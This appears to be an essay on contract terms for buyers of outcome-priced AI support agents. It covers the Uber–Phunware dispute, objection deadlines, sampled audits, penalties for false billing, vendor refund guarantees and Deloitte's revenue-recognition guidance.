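Phunware, one of the unpaid suppliers, sued for $3.09 million after Uber left five of Fetch's invoices unpaid and Fetch didn't pay Phunware. Marketing Dive noted that Uber had relied on an internal review instead of an outside audit. But Phunware is a poor example of a wronged supplier, because the court dismissed its complaint as a sanction and Phunware ended up paying Uber.

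In both cases, Uber stopped paying before anyone neutral had looked at the evidence, which would have left an honest supplier exposed to nonpayment. Neither case proves that Uber invented its fraud claims. Going to court was also expensive. Phunware's former law firm claimed $2,193,852 in fees for the case, according to a settlement filed by Phunware (2024), and Futu's *Phunware* (2024) reports that Phunware agreed to pay that amount. The fees came to about 70% of the invoices Phunware had sued over, although the same case included Uber's claim for up to $17 million.

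### Rules for a fair objection

The retailer should have a deadline for objecting, such as 30 days after the invoice. An Uber employee raised serious concerns about Phunware in 2016, according to Reed Smith (2021), but the dispute didn't reach court until the following autumn. With a deadline, the vendor learns of a problem while it can still fix the agent, and it knows when it can keep the payment. The retailer should be able to reopen an old invoice only if the vendor hid or altered records.

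Both sides also need the raw data. According to AdExchanger, Uber alleged that Phunware's software had filled in reports with randomly picked app names, so more such reports would not have settled the dispute. The vendor should hand over transcripts and tool logs, and the retailer the ledger entries and customer contacts behind each objection. If one side can't produce its records for a case, it loses that case.

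The retailer should pay whatever it doesn't dispute. If it objects to 3,000 cases, it can withhold those fees and any penalties, but it still owes $57,000 for the others. The contract should also specify the sampling method, including the random draw and the lower-limit rule from the audit, so that neither side can pick a method after seeing the results.

A neutral expert can settle disputes that the two sides can't, but ruling on every case can cost more than the cases are worth. At $300 an hour and four minutes a case, ruling on 1,000 disputed cases would cost $20,000. Even with a $5 penalty for each, those cases are worth only $6,000. The expert could instead rule on a random 50 for $1,000 and apply the result to the rest. Uber and Phunware agreed to a similarly quick procedure in their settlement, with certain later disputes going to a single arbitrator under streamlined rules.

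False objections need a penalty too. If the retailer rejects a true case and the vendor doesn't contest it, the retailer gains $6.00, the fee plus the vendor's penalty. Suppose the retailer owes the vendor $5 for each objection the expert overturns. The retailer would still profit from false objections unless the vendor got more than about 55% of them overturned. The vendor can afford to contest them if it can send 50 cases to an expert, but not if it has to argue over every dollar.

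Some wrong answers are the retailer's fault. A blog post, digidai's *HR AI Vendors Want Outcome Pricing. CFOs Want Refund Rights* (2026), suggests sorting disputes by cause. If the retailer's returns page was out of date and the agent quoted it correctly, the vendor could keep its fee. If the agent skipped a required step, the vendor would refund the fee. This would stop the retailer from claiming refunds for its own mistakes, but there is no evidence yet of how it works in practice.

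### What agent vendors refund now

Current contracts mostly offer two kinds of refund, one of which applies to single cases. Fin, for example, treats a case as resolved after 24 hours of silence, but it applies a deduction if the customer returns, even in a later billing period.

The other kind is a guarantee for new customers. Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* refunds up to $1 million in fees if a customer cancels its first purchase within the refund period. Intercom also advertises a $1 million payment to high-volume customers in a special programme if the agent's resolution rate stays below 65%. Two smaller vendors, Richpanel (with its *50% Resolution Guarantee*) and Fini, offer similar terms.

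| Vendor | Promise | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fin, new customers | Satisfaction in the first 90 days | Up to $1 million of fees back, if the customer cancels |
| Fin, special programme | At least 65% resolved | $1 million |
| Richpanel | At least 50% of eligible conversations resolved within 30 days of launch | Subscription fees for those 30 days |
| Fini | Targets that include 90% of eligible queries resolved | Subscription fees for the first 90 days |

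Fin's money-back offer doesn't help a retailer that wants to keep the agent and dispute 3,000 cases, because the retailer has to cancel to get the refund. Fini requires at least 100,000 AI-handled interactions in the 90 days and excludes difficult work such as fraud reviews.

Guarantees based on a resolution rate can also make false reports more valuable. Suppose the retailer's vendor promised to resolve 60% of conversations or return the month's fees. If it resolved only 57,000 of the 100,000 conversations, an honest count would require it to refund the whole month's fees. By reporting 3,000 failures as successes, it would collect $60,000 instead of nothing. The retailer should accept such a guarantee only if its own records or an audit determine the rate.

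Buyers who pay in advance give up the benefit of delaying payment. A buyer that takes Zendesk's 25% discount for buying in advance should make sure it gets credits back for false cases, and cash for any credits left when the contract ends.

### How vendors account for reversible fees

Refund rights also affect when a vendor can report its fees as revenue. Deloitte's *Accounting for Outcome-Based Pricing in an Agentic AI Software Product*, published in June 2026, applies US revenue rules to these contracts. If the vendor charges a fixed price per result and the contract defines success clearly, the vendor can generally record each fee when the result meets that definition.

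A contract can define a billable result as one that nobody reverses or challenges within a set period. In one of Deloitte's examples, a vendor earns $1.25 for each supplier invoice its agents process without human help, but only if nobody reverses the entry for cause within an agreed window. With a seven-day window, a vendor may have to wait until July to record the fee for a case its agent handled on June 28.

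Fees that depend on a whole year's results are harder to record, because the vendor has to estimate them at the start and update the estimate during the year. It can count as revenue only an amount that it probably won't have to reduce significantly later. If the retailer's vendor had a long record of refunding 5%, it might count $57,000 of a $60,000 invoice. A start-up with no record might have to count less, and would look smaller to investors and lenders. Monthly settlement and a short refund period therefore help honest start-ups in particular.

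Another of Deloitte's examples would be easy to report but risky for the buyer. The vendor receives $12,000 if its agent resolves 60% to 69% of eligible requests in a month, and nothing if it resolves less than 60%. The case that lifts the agent to 60% is worth $12,000, so the vendor has a strong reason to dispute or relabel it. A flat fee per case avoids this jump in payment.

### Terms for the retailer

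| Term | Retailer's contract |
|---|---|
| Invoice | On the 1st of each month, with a job number for every case |
| First payment | 85% by the 15th |
| Objections | By the 30th, with a reason and records for each case |
| Second payment | The undisputed remainder by the 15th of the next month |
| Confirmed false case | No fee, and the vendor owes $5 |
| Audit of answers | 400 at random. If the lower limit is above 2%, the vendor repays that estimate plus 25% |
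| Overturned objection | The retailer pays the fee plus $5 |
| Neutral expert | Rules on 50 random disputed cases within 15 days. Each side pays in proportion to the cases it loses |
| Good record | No holdback after six audits in a row that find less than 2% false |
| Change of model | 14 days' notice, and the holdback returns for three months |
| Termination | After two audits in a row above 10%, or if the vendor alters records. The vendor may leave if the retailer withholds undisputed fees |

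Suppose the retailer's ledger check rejects 1,000 of the billed changes, and its audit finds 32 false answers in the sample of 400.

| Deduction | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fees for 1,000 rejected changes | $1,000 |
| Fees for false answers, at the lower limit | $2,500 |
| 25% surcharge on that estimate | $625 |
| $5 for each of the 1,032 confirmed false cases | $5,160 |
| Total | $9,285 |

The $9,000 holdback covers nearly all of this, and the retailer can deduct the other $285 from the next invoice. The surcharge is needed because the lower limit is set to underestimate the number of false answers. If there were 3,200 false answers and no surcharge, the vendor would repay $2,500 and owe $160 in penalties for the 32 in the sample, leaving it $540 better off than if it had reported honestly. The surcharge leaves it $85 worse off instead.

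Courts may refuse to enforce an agreed penalty that is far above the buyer's likely loss. Phunware's settlement with Uber included a $900,000 charge if Phunware missed a payment, and a statement that this sum was not unreasonable. The retailer should record how it arrived at $5. A failed case typically costs it about $4 in staff time for a second conversation, plus the cost of checking.

Under these terms, the vendor could still keep fees for some false answers. If the audit found only 12, too few to justify extending the refund to the whole bill, the vendor would repay those 12 fees and $60 in penalties but keep roughly $1,130 in fees for other false answers. The retailer could accept that loss in exchange for about two cents off the $1.00 fee. This would be cheaper than reviewing enough answers to prove the remaining false charges.
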